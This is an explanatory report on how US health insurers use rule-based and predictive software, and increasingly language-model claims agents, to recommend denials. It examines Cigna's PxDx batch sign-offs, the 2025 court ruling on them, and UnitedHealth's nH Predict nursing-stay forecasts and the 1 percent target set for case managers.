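# Automated Claim Denials in Insurance and the Oversight of AI Claims Agents

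## How insurers decide claims and where software enters

Health insurers in the United States check, before or after treatment, whether a patient's plan covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it. If either answer is no, they refuse to pay. A decision to refuse, reduce or end coverage or payment is called a denial, or an adverse determination in statutes. Insurers have long used software for parts of this work, and some now use it to recommend the denial itself, usually with an employee or a contracted doctor signing the result. Patients have sued over such systems, and a growing number of states have passed laws that require a human decision. How well that requirement protects patients depends on what the person who signs has seen and on what a patient can do afterwards.

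### From request to appeal

Suppose a doctor prescribes 18 sessions of physical therapy. The doctor's staff confirm that the patient is insured and check whether the plan requires prior authorization, an approval that the provider must obtain before treatment for the insurer to pay. Checking is difficult because insurers' requirements differ. Four large insurers together require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, and only 3 percent of those codes are on all four lists, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), which grew out of a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held with insurers, hospitals and technology companies. The staff then send the request with supporting notes, usually still by hand, telephone or fax.

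An employee or program at the insurer checks that the file is complete and compares it with the insurer's criteria for medical necessity, the standard in law or contract that care must meet before the plan covers it. If a doctor requests 18 sessions and the guideline supports only 12, the insurer may approve 12 and refuse the other six, which counts as a partial denial. A disputed file goes to a medical director, a doctor whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide on medical necessity. The treating doctor can argue the case with a doctor who works for the insurer in a "peer-to-peer" review. A 2024 federal rule gives Medicare and Medicaid plans run by private insurers 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven days to decide any other.

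Many disputes have little to do with medicine. A request can meet every clinical criterion and still fail because a document is missing or the patient's name does not match the insurer's records. PHTI separates these clerical failures from requests that need clinical judgment, but counts of denials combine the two. PHTI adds that reviewers often cannot tell which kind of request they have until they are well into the file.

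After the therapy, the clinic sends the insurer a claim, which is a bill with codes for the diagnosis and the procedures. The insurer adjudicates the claim, meaning it decides whether to pay and how much. It may check medical necessity again at this point, and it may also check during a long treatment. Checks of whether care is needed and covered are called utilization review, whether they happen before, during or after treatment.

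A patient who receives a denial can ask the insurer to reconsider, which is an internal appeal. If the insurer holds to its decision, patients with private coverage can take certain kinds of denial to an independent reviewer outside the company. Medicare and Medicaid have appeal procedures of their own. Few people know how any of this works: in a 2023 survey that KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cites, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. (KFF is a health policy research organization.)

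### Who saves money when an insurer says no

An insurer saves the price of a treatment when its denial stands. PHTI estimates that one round of prior authorization costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, so for a hospital stay or a cancer drug, the saving is far larger than the cost of the review. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) traces an "automation arms race" to these incentives: insurers automate cost control and providers automate their replies. If the provider appeals and wins, the insurer has paid for the treatment and two reviews, and the patient has waited for care or gone without it in the meantime.

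Who keeps the saving depends on the type of plan, and so do the rules that govern the decision.

Traditional Medicare is the federal government's insurance for older and disabled people. It pays for each service, so a denial saves public money. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, has required prior authorization only for a short list of services, such as some outpatient procedures and non-emergency ambulance rides. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR that extends the list in six states and has AI companies review the requests.

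Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member, so the insurer keeps whatever it does not spend on care. Ninety-nine percent of members need prior authorization for some services. The plans must not apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity.

Most employer plans come under ERISA, a federal law that the Department of Labor enforces. Many employers self-insure, meaning they pay workers' claims from their own funds and hire an insurer or another administrator to process them. The employer then keeps the money saved by a denial, though the administrator has an incentive to keep the employer as a client. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the department has not yet explained what that means when software does part of the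 review. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), ERISA would probably override state laws on AI in claims review for self-insured plans, which cover most workers with insurance through their jobs.

State-regulated plans are policies that people buy for themselves or that employers buy from an insurer instead of paying claims directly. The insurer pays for care under these plans. State insurance departments supervise its decisions, and federal rules set a minimum of appeal rights. Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, mostly works through private managed care companies. Federal rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make these companies' denial decisions.

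### How often insurers deny and how seldom patients appeal

Published figures cover some of these plans well and others barely. The Medicare numbers below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and the rest come from KFF's marketplace analysis. HealthCare.gov is the federal marketplace for individual policies.

| Plans and type of decision | Year | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that reversed the denial |
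|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization | fiscal 2024 (appeals: 2022) | 22.9% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims | 2024 | 19% | under 1% | about 34% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization | 2019 | nearly 13% | no figure | no figure |
| Individual and group plans, claims other than pharmacy | 2024 | 16% | not public | not public |
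| Self-insured employer plans | none | no national data | no national data | no national data |

The rows can't be used to rank the programs, because the programs review different kinds of requests and claims. Traditional Medicare denies a large share of a small number of requests, because it requires prior authorization mainly where it suspects overuse. It received about 2 requests per 100 beneficiaries in 2024, compared with 170 per 100 members in Medicare Advantage. The figures from HealthCare.gov insurers cover claims for care that patients have already received. Only 5 percent of the reasons these insurers gave for denying in-network claims concerned medical necessity. Another 25 percent were administrative, 13 percent concerned services the plan excludes, 9 percent concerned a missing authorization or referral, and 36 percent were listed as "other".

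Comparing companies by denial rate can mislead in the same way. Among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate, 12.8 percent, and Elevance the lowest, 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth handled 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0, so each refused about 13 requests per hundred members. Humana, with 2.2 requests per member and a denial rate of 5.8 percent, also refused about 13 per hundred. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a denial rate of 12.3 percent, refused about 36 per hundred, and it overturned its denials in 95.5 percent of the appeals it received.

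Of the Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed, 80.7 percent were reversed, but the wrongful denial rate, meaning the share of all denials that were wrong under the coverage rules, could be well below that. KFF points out that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document. Patients and doctors also choose which denials to appeal, presumably the ones they expect to win, so the appealed cases are a poor guide to the rest. The wrongful denial rate could still be high enough to matter, since nobody rechecks denials that aren't appealed. Appeals reversed roughly 380,000 of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and more than nine in ten stood. On HealthCare.gov, patients appealed about three in every thousand denials. An error in a program that recommends denials would therefore mostly go uncorrected unless someone caught it before the letter went out.

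### Four kinds of software

The oldest claims software applies fixed rules. A programmer lists which procedure codes the insurer will pay for with which diagnosis codes, and the program lets a claim through or stops it. It uses no information about the patient beyond the codes on the bill. The same claim always gets the same result, and anyone who has the list can check it. Cigna's PxDx, a system behind a well-known dispute over bulk denials, worked this way.

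A predictive model finds patterns in thousands of past cases and uses them to estimate something about a new one, such as the chance that a request meets the criteria. UnitedHealth's nH Predict, for example, estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with these models. They give little explanation of why a particular patient got a particular result. And if an insurer trains one on its own earlier decisions, the training treats old denials as correct answers, including mistaken ones.

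Insurers use or are testing language models, the technology behind chatbots, to pull facts from scanned records, summarize doctors' notes and draft letters. A person still decides the claim, but may rely on the summary to do so. Mello and colleagues worry that a summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. If the summary omits the line that justifies the treatment, a reviewer who does not open the record will not see it.

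A claims agent is a system built on a language model that reads a file, uses tools and takes a claim through several steps toward a decision. It might look up the policy, ask the clinic for a missing test result, compare the file with the criteria and propose an outcome. By the time a person reviews the claim, the agent has already made smaller choices about what to search for and how much information is enough. Vendors now sell claims agents. Insurers can also combine all four, for instance by using fixed rules to clear the simple claims and a language model to prepare the rest for a medical director.

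### What insurers report about their use of AI

The most detailed survey comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. Sixteen states questioned 93 health insurers between October 2024 and January 2025, and 84 percent said they used AI, according to the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) also counts insurers that were planning to use AI or experimenting with it, which raises the figure to 92 percent. Earlier surveys with somewhat different definitions put the figure at 88 percent for car insurers, 70 percent for home insurers and 58 percent for life insurers.

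The widely repeated survey figure that 12 percent of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations includes companies that were only planning or exploring such use. Of 76 insurers that sell individual policies, nine were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial, and four of those nine had it in operation. For approvals, 52 of the 76 were using, planning or exploring AI, and 29 had it in operation. Asked how much of their AI ran with no human involvement, 54 of 84 companies answered none.

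These answers probably understate how much software contributes to denials. The NAIC's definition of AI excludes programs that follow fixed rules, so an insurer could stop thousands of claims with a code-matching list and truthfully report no AI in its denials. It could also report none if a language model summarized the file for a doctor who then refused the claim. The answers are not fully consistent either, since only 18 companies said, in response to a more general question, that they were using AI anywhere in prior authorization. The states had promised not to use the answers to judge compliance, which removed one reason for insurers to slant them, but nobody checked the answers against the systems themselves.

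DataSpring's *2025 CAQH Index* (2025) is a newer survey but offers much less evidence. In its data from the summer of 2025, nearly 60 percent of medical plans reported using AI, and of those, 78 percent used it to process prior authorization requests and 67 percent to detect fraud. Nearly every percentage given for medical plans is a multiple of one-ninth, which suggests that the detailed answers came from about nine plans.

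### The case for automation

Insurers defend prior authorization first, then automation as a way to do it better. AHIP (2025), their trade association, describes prior authorization as a safety check based on clinical standards and reports that 93 percent of medical claims in commercial plans never go through it. PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization lowers medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, and when CMS required it for routine ambulance rides, Medicare saved about $650 million over four years. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing by the Kansas legislature's research staff, cites a federal advisory commission's finding that some studies show savings with no loss of quality. The commission also warned that prior authorization can delay or block care that patients need.

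Speed is the strongest argument for using this software. Insurers approve more than nine in ten Medicare Advantage requests in full, so software that recognizes the clear approvals spares most patients a wait and gives reviewers more time for difficult requests. Mello and colleagues support this use, though they are critical of much else. In June 2025, more than 50 insurers pledged to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* reports that the share was then about 20 percent, based on figures the insurers gave state regulators. In self-reported results from an early pilot, Optum Rx and the Cleveland Clinic had 68 percent fewer denials for missing information.

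Consistency and fraud detection are also reasonable arguments for using software. Two reviewers at the same insurer can read the same criteria differently, and a program can look for fraud across millions of bills, which no clerk could do. PHTI cites an estimate that fraud and abuse in American health care amount to $59 billion to $84 billion a year.

PHTI found no evidence yet that AI reduces the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. Participants in its workshop described "bot wars", in which the insurer's program and the hospital's program send each other ever more messages about one request. Even if the cost of a review falls, patients may not benefit. An insurer has little reason to question a $60 test when each review costs $40 or $50, but it could afford to question every such test if a review cost a few cents.

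## Cigna's bulk sign-off of denials

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has for more than a decade used a program called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to decide whether to pay for common tests and minor procedures. The program checks a claim's procedure and diagnosis codes against a list, and when they don't match, a doctor signs the denial. In March 2023, journalists reported that Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, and patients sued that summer. If the reports are right, this was nominal review, or rubber-stamping, in which a person signs a decision without independently judging it.

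### From two codes to a denial letter

PxDx runs after treatment. Suppose a patient with bone pain has a vitamin D test. The clinic sends Cigna a bill with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis, and the software checks whether that diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test. For vitamin D, the list has more than 200 codes, according to an undated Cigna fact sheet. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software passes the claim to a medical director as a proposed denial. The medical director signs these denials electronically in batches, and the patient receives a letter under the doctor's name refusing payment on the grounds that the test was not medically necessary. The clinic can then send the bill again with a different diagnosis code, or someone can appeal.

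This check is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The software makes no predictions and is not trained on past cases, so whatever went wrong at Cigna did not depend on advanced AI.

Cigna built PxDx to save money on small claims. Former executives told ProPublica, the nonprofit news organization that investigated the system, that denying a claim on medical grounds normally meant having a nurse screen it and a medical director review it, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test cost less than that. In 2010, Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, to look for savings. His team had already built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and at Cigna it drew up the list that became PxDx.

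In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. In an internal presentation that year, staff estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Staff also expected "a negative customer experience" and higher costs for some patients, but Cigna added the test.

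There is a reasonable case for such a list. Doctors order some tests that do nothing for the patient, and a published rule treats everyone alike. Muney said the aim was to refuse claims for unneeded or even harmful care, which Cigna had a right to refuse. But the software checks only the codes. If the list omits a good reason for a test, or the clinic enters the wrong code, the claim fails, and only the doctor's review could catch the mistake before the denial letter goes out.

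### What ProPublica reported

Patrick Rucker and colleagues investigated that review for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service. They used internal presentations, a spreadsheet that tracked medical directors' work, and interviews with former Cigna doctors and executives, some of whom spoke anonymously. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

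That works out to 360,000 seconds, or about 100 hours, of review for all the denials together. One doctor working full time would have worked more than three times as many hours over the same two months. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed about 75 of them working full time on these reviews alone. Instead, three medical directors accounted for at least 264,000 of the denials, and one of the three for 121,000.

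A former Cigna doctor described the job as "click and submit" and said 50 denials took about ten seconds. Two former doctors called the system unfair to patients and said the claims they received lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. Muney told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials.

ProPublica did not explain how Cigna's records measured the time. Cigna has since called the 1.2 seconds inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which it and the patients suing it each set out their case, but it gave no other figure. Even if the true time were ten times longer, nobody could have read a patient's record in 12 seconds.

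Neither Cigna nor ProPublica has published an override rate, the share of the software's proposed denials that the doctors changed. The spreadsheet had a column for the number of PxDx cases each medical director handled, and the former doctors said these figures were total denials. If every case handled was a denial, the override rate was close to zero. On this account, Cigna's doctors had hardly any evidence to check the software's answers against, and people often accept a machine's wrong answer even when they can see evidence that contradicts it.

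One of the denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland whose doctor had ordered a vitamin D test for bone pain in the fall of 2021. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors document a deficiency by testing for it. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

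A single case can't establish how often the list was wrong, and neither side has published a wrongful denial rate for PxDx. In one document, Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, as van Terheyden did. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without an appeal.

Some people inside Cigna had doubts about whether such fast denials were legal, but a former official who helped conceive the program said the legal department approved it. In response to the reporters' description, the Maryland Insurance Administration said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with a state law that requires them to be objective and flexible in each case.

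### Cigna's reply

Cigna says the press misrepresented a simple way of paying doctors faster. Its defense covers the kind of claims involved, the effect on patients, the technology and the money, and some of it is right.

PxDx does not stop anyone from getting treatment because, according to a Cigna press release (2023), the review takes place after the patient has received care and the doctor has billed for it. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for a service it refuses to cover. In that case the doctor loses the money. Patients who go outside the network may have to pay the bill themselves, as Cigna's lawyers acknowledged in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*. Cigna's staff had foreseen in 2014 that patients' out-of-pocket costs would be higher.

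Cigna also describes PxDx as small. The company says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests, that it pays 94 percent of these claims automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims. These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials over two months in early 2022, or about 5,000 a day. If the same percentages held then, at least 5 million claims would have gone through PxDx in those two months, out of more than 30 million claims of every kind. Those totals are plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people.

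Whether PxDx speeds up payment depends on how Cigna handled the claim before. A service that a nurse used to check may well get paid sooner now. It is hard to see any gain for the nerve test, since Cigna had been paying those claims without review.

PxDx uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning, as Cigna says, but it does use an algorithm, which Cigna denies. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that leads from an input to a result, and PxDx matches codes against a list. In its formal answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The admission matters more than the label, because the patients say their plans promised that a doctor would decide medical necessity.

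Cigna compares PxDx to Medicare, where it says CMS refuses a claim that lacks an appropriate diagnosis code and gives the doctor no chance to discuss it with a medical director. ProPublica, however, reported that the automatic checks in Medicare and Medicaid catch wrongly coded claims and do not reject any on medical grounds. Even Cigna's description gives its case little support, because the CMS denials it describes are administrative and are not presented as a doctor's judgment, whereas Cigna's letter to van Terheyden carried a medical director's signature.

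A clinic that receives a PxDx denial can resubmit the bill with an updated diagnosis code, and Cigna pays automatically if the codes now match. This quickly fixes a coding mistake, but it doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis code was correct and whose good reason for the test was missing from the list.

Cigna says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. The claim about savings is largely right for self-insured employers but less convincing where Cigna itself is the insurer, and Muney was certain that PxDx had increased the company's profits. ProPublica did not report any bonus for denials, but it found that Cigna gave each medical director a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

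The most important disagreement is about what the doctors did, though the two sides' accounts are closer than they sound. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Its lawyers later said that a medical director looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if the service appeared unnecessary. They did not list the patient's medical record among the items examined.

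### What the judge decided in March 2025

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members of Cigna plans sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023, on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case had six plaintiffs by the time Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss it and denied the rest, in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

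At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The order therefore does not find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, or that Cigna did anything illegal. Readers could easily miss this from the headlines alone. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that the judge had dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, which its title does not mention. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explained that such a ruling leaves the merits undecided.

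Drozd did weigh evidence on one point. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and that it had sent no such letter to three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs produced nothing to contradict this, so Drozd found that PxDx had played no part in those three denials. One of the three plaintiffs was Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, whose dispute was about an ultrasound. Cigna had told reporters in 2023, according to Healthcare Finance News, that it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the people suing it, and its doubts were justified in her case.

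The plaintiffs had brought three claims:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits, under ERISA | Payment of the refused claims | Dismissed for all six |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | An order to stop the practice, and the money Cigna gained from it | Survived for Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas |
| Unfair competition, under California law | An order to stop the practice, and repayment | Survived for Dababneh and Abbas |

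The first claim failed because the plaintiffs had not identified any term in their plans that entitled them to the treatment. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's medical coverage policy, which describes when an ultrasound is necessary, but Judge Drozd treated that policy as Cigna's own guideline rather than part of the plan. He gave the plaintiffs a chance to rewrite the claim, and they chose not to. The lawsuit now concerns only how Cigna made its decisions, not whether it owed these patients the money.

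Rentsch lost the state claim because it came too late. According to the plaintiffs' own complaint, a 2016 denial letter had mentioned PxDx. (Cigna has since denied sending that letter.) The fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depends on what Rentsch actually knew, and Rentsch says the ProPublica article was the first explanation of what Cigna was doing. That is easy to believe, because a patient who saw the name of a program in a letter could not have known that the doctor had not opened the file.

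### Why a plan's promise matters under ERISA

ERISA treats a company that decides claims for an employer's plan as a fiduciary, who must act solely in the members' interest and follow the plan's documents. The law also requires the plan to give specific written reasons for a denial and allow a fair appeal. Under the Department of Labor's regulations, a different person must decide the appeal afresh and consult a qualified health professional if the denial rested on a medical judgment.

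These rules do not require a doctor for the first decision. If only one patient in 20 appeals, the other 19 never reach the stage where federal rules guarantee a medical opinion. The plaintiffs argued in the *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Cigna had broken the claims procedures and that they therefore did not have to finish the appeal process before suing. Drozd did not rule on that argument in his order.

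An insurance plan can itself require a doctor to make the decision. According to the plaintiffs, their plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors had done so, since the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Judge Drozd assumed for the sake of argument that Cigna was entitled to the most lenient standard, under which a court accepts a plan administrator's reading unless it conflicts with the plain language of the plan. He rejected Cigna's reading even under that standard, because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

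This reasoning could matter beyond Cigna, because many plans promise a doctor's decision, many laws require one, and the argument doesn't depend on how many seconds the doctor took. But a ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. Drozd also did not say how much a medical director must read before the decision counts as the doctor's own, so a case where the doctor spent a minute reading the codes and the coverage policy would be harder to decide. An insurer could also remove the promise from its plans, unless a law required a doctor to decide.

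California has such a law, which predates SB 1120, the state's 2024 law on AI in utilization review. The older law allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Judge Drozd held that ERISA did not override this requirement, because the requirement regulates insurance. Here the speed of the review did matter to him, because he reasoned that doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the software, let alone make the decision.

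Drozd held that the plaintiffs could use their fiduciary claim to seek at least an order changing how Cigna handles claims. He left open whether they could also recover money under ERISA, so winning on the fiduciary claim might not get anyone's bill paid.

### The case since the order

Abbas left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), an agreement between the two sides. Dababneh and Rentsch remain as plaintiffs, but Rentsch no longer has a state claim, so only Dababneh is still pursuing the California part of the lawsuit.

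Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The lawyers are coordinating with a second proposed class action, Snyder v. Cigna, which patients filed in Connecticut in November 2023. Those patients also allege that PxDx violated ERISA and state unfair competition law. Cigna asked the Connecticut court to dismiss that suit too, arguing that it relied on a misleading article, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The two cases use the same search terms and draw on the files of the same Cigna employees. Since March 2026 the parties have agreed that each Cigna witness will testify only once for both cases, so the same testimony about what medical directors saw on their screens could help decide both.

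The next question in California is whether Dababneh and Rentsch may represent everyone else whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. Under the schedule the parties proposed in August 2026, the plaintiffs were to file their arguments on October 29, 2026, and briefing would continue until March 2027. The plaintiffs say Cigna applied one process to everybody, so one trial can settle whether it was lawful. Cigna answers that each service has its own coverage policy, that only some patients appealed, and that many never had to pay a bill. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument on an order to stop the practice, since the doctors signed denials in batches regardless of the test. Cigna's objections carry more weight on repayment, because a court would have to work out which patients lost money and how much.

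## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the Medicare Advantage rules

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns a program called nH Predict that forecasts how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. In 2023, journalists reported that managers pressed staff to end patients' coverage by the forecast date, and patients sued that November. Unlike Cigna's doctors, who reportedly worked from little more than the codes on a bill, UnitedHealth's staff had the medical records and often spoke with the patients. They had the information to correct a bad forecast, and the dispute is over whether the company let them do so.

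### How the forecast works

Medicare pays for up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy, if a patient still needs such care after a hospital stay. An insurer saves a lot by moving patients home sooner. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay and about $1,900 for 30 days of home health visits, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

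Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news organization STAT, described how a case manager at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs nH Predict, used the program to produce a forecast. The patient was a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager entered his diagnoses and answered a series of questions, including how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. The program compared him with similar patients in a database of 6 million and, within minutes, estimated a stay of 17 days. Its report also covers a patient's mobility, mental capacity and likely care needs, and gives a target discharge date. Staff run the program while a patient is in the hospital and again at the nursing facility.

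The forecast is based on an average, so it will be too short for many patients even when the average is right. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told Ross and Herman that the neediest patients would suffer, because nobody can know at admission what will happen later. Her objection is to using the forecast as a deadline. Several former naviHealth employees found the program helpful for understanding a patient's condition and objected only to how managers applied it.

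Past stays are also a doubtful guide to what patients need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out to the reporters that some people leave nursing homes because they have recovered, but others leave because they can't afford to stay or because family can look after them. naviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members. Some of them presumably left when their insurer stopped paying, so past denials may have shortened the forecasts. Outsiders cannot tell how much this affects the forecasts, because naviHealth has not disclosed all the sources of its data and, when STAT investigated, had published no study of the program's accuracy.

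### From a forecast to a cutoff date

A naviHealth case manager gathers the records, runs nH Predict and follows the patient's progress. The case manager then either asks for more days or recommends a denial, and a doctor employed as a medical reviewer makes the final decision. If the doctor ends coverage, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage with the date payment will stop. A patient who stays past that date may have to pay the nursing home's full price.

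naviHealth organized the work around the forecast date, although nothing in these steps requires payment to stop then. Former employees said the company told them to time their reviews so that patients could leave on that exact day. One training document told case managers to mention the tentative date on their first visit and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. If a nursing home considered a patient unsafe to leave, another document suggested replying that the forecast already allowed for severity and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said that document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

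An nH Predict forecast was among the reasons given for denying care to Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. Her case began in June 2019, a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and her insurer was another company, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth. nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that number in concluding that she had recovered enough, and on the 17th day Security Health Plan stopped paying. Her medical notes recorded that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision speculative and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

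Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealth member, broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks, but nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealth stopped paying shortly after the predicted end of her stay, while staff still had to move her with a mechanical lift. Millam lost her first two appeals, stayed for almost three months and ran up a bill of nearly $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay all of it.

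A successful appeal may only delay the loss of coverage, because the insurer can issue a new denial within days and the patient has to win every appeal to stay covered. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth's decisions to end his coverage in July 2022. A third denial came a few days after the second win, and he lost that appeal. He went home with a fever and was soon back in the hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. Nobody has shown that a longer stay before he went home would have prevented the illness.

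### The 1 percent target

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020 for $2.5 billion. Former employees told Ross and Herman that the forecast then changed from a rough guide into a date they had to meet. Internal documents support them. In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the forecast length, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 percent.

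The target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined. If nH Predict forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. One patient could stay a week longer than forecast, as long as others left early. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to the hospital or chose to go home, and their short stays left some room for others to stay longer.

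Even so, 1 percent is a very narrow margin for something as variable as recovery from a stroke or a broken hip. Suppose a case manager had 50 patients in a month, each with a forecast stay of 17 days, and the forecasts were right on average but individual stays typically differed from them by about eight days. The forecasts would add up to 850 days, and the target would allow only 8.5 more. Chance alone could easily move the actual total by 50 days in either direction, so a case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would miss the target in more than four months out of ten.

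Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for filing documents late and missing performance goals, including this one. She and two other former case managers said the company refused most of their requests for longer stays. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs to his home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch thought Medicare's rules probably did not support a longer stay for him, so an insurer could have refused it without an algorithm.

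### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict makes no decisions and that medical directors make every denial according to Medicare's coverage criteria. It says the program helps families and nursing homes plan for the patient's return home. A naviHealth spokesperson called the predictions "estimates only" in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The company told STAT that the 1 percent target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. It said supervisors would not apply the target to an individual patient and would look for the reasons if a case manager missed it.

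There is a good case for sending patients home earlier. Nursing homes earn more when patients stay longer. Tom Scully, who ran Medicare before founding naviHealth, recalled that many patients stayed 20 days simply because Medicare's rules allowed it. Most people would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. Some studies cited by the Senate subcommittee found that Medicare Advantage members used less of this care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better. Such comparisons mostly use data from 2018 or earlier.

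The company's description of the target is less persuasive. A 1 percent margin would make sense for a whole company, where chance differences largely cancel out, but the documents listed it as a goal for individual case managers. A presentation to staff also gave month-by-month results.

A doctor signs each denial, as one did at Cigna. But when naviHealth employees complained in 2021 that a medical reviewer kept rejecting their requests for more days, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In two of the cases they raised, the patient still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A senior naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its reviewers to read the whole file.

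Ross and Herman had internal documents and eight interviews with former employees. These are good evidence that the pressure existed, but they can't show how often it changed a decision. The override rate, meaning the share of patients for whom doctors approved days beyond the forecast, would help, but UnitedHealth has not published it.

### What the Senate's denial rates show

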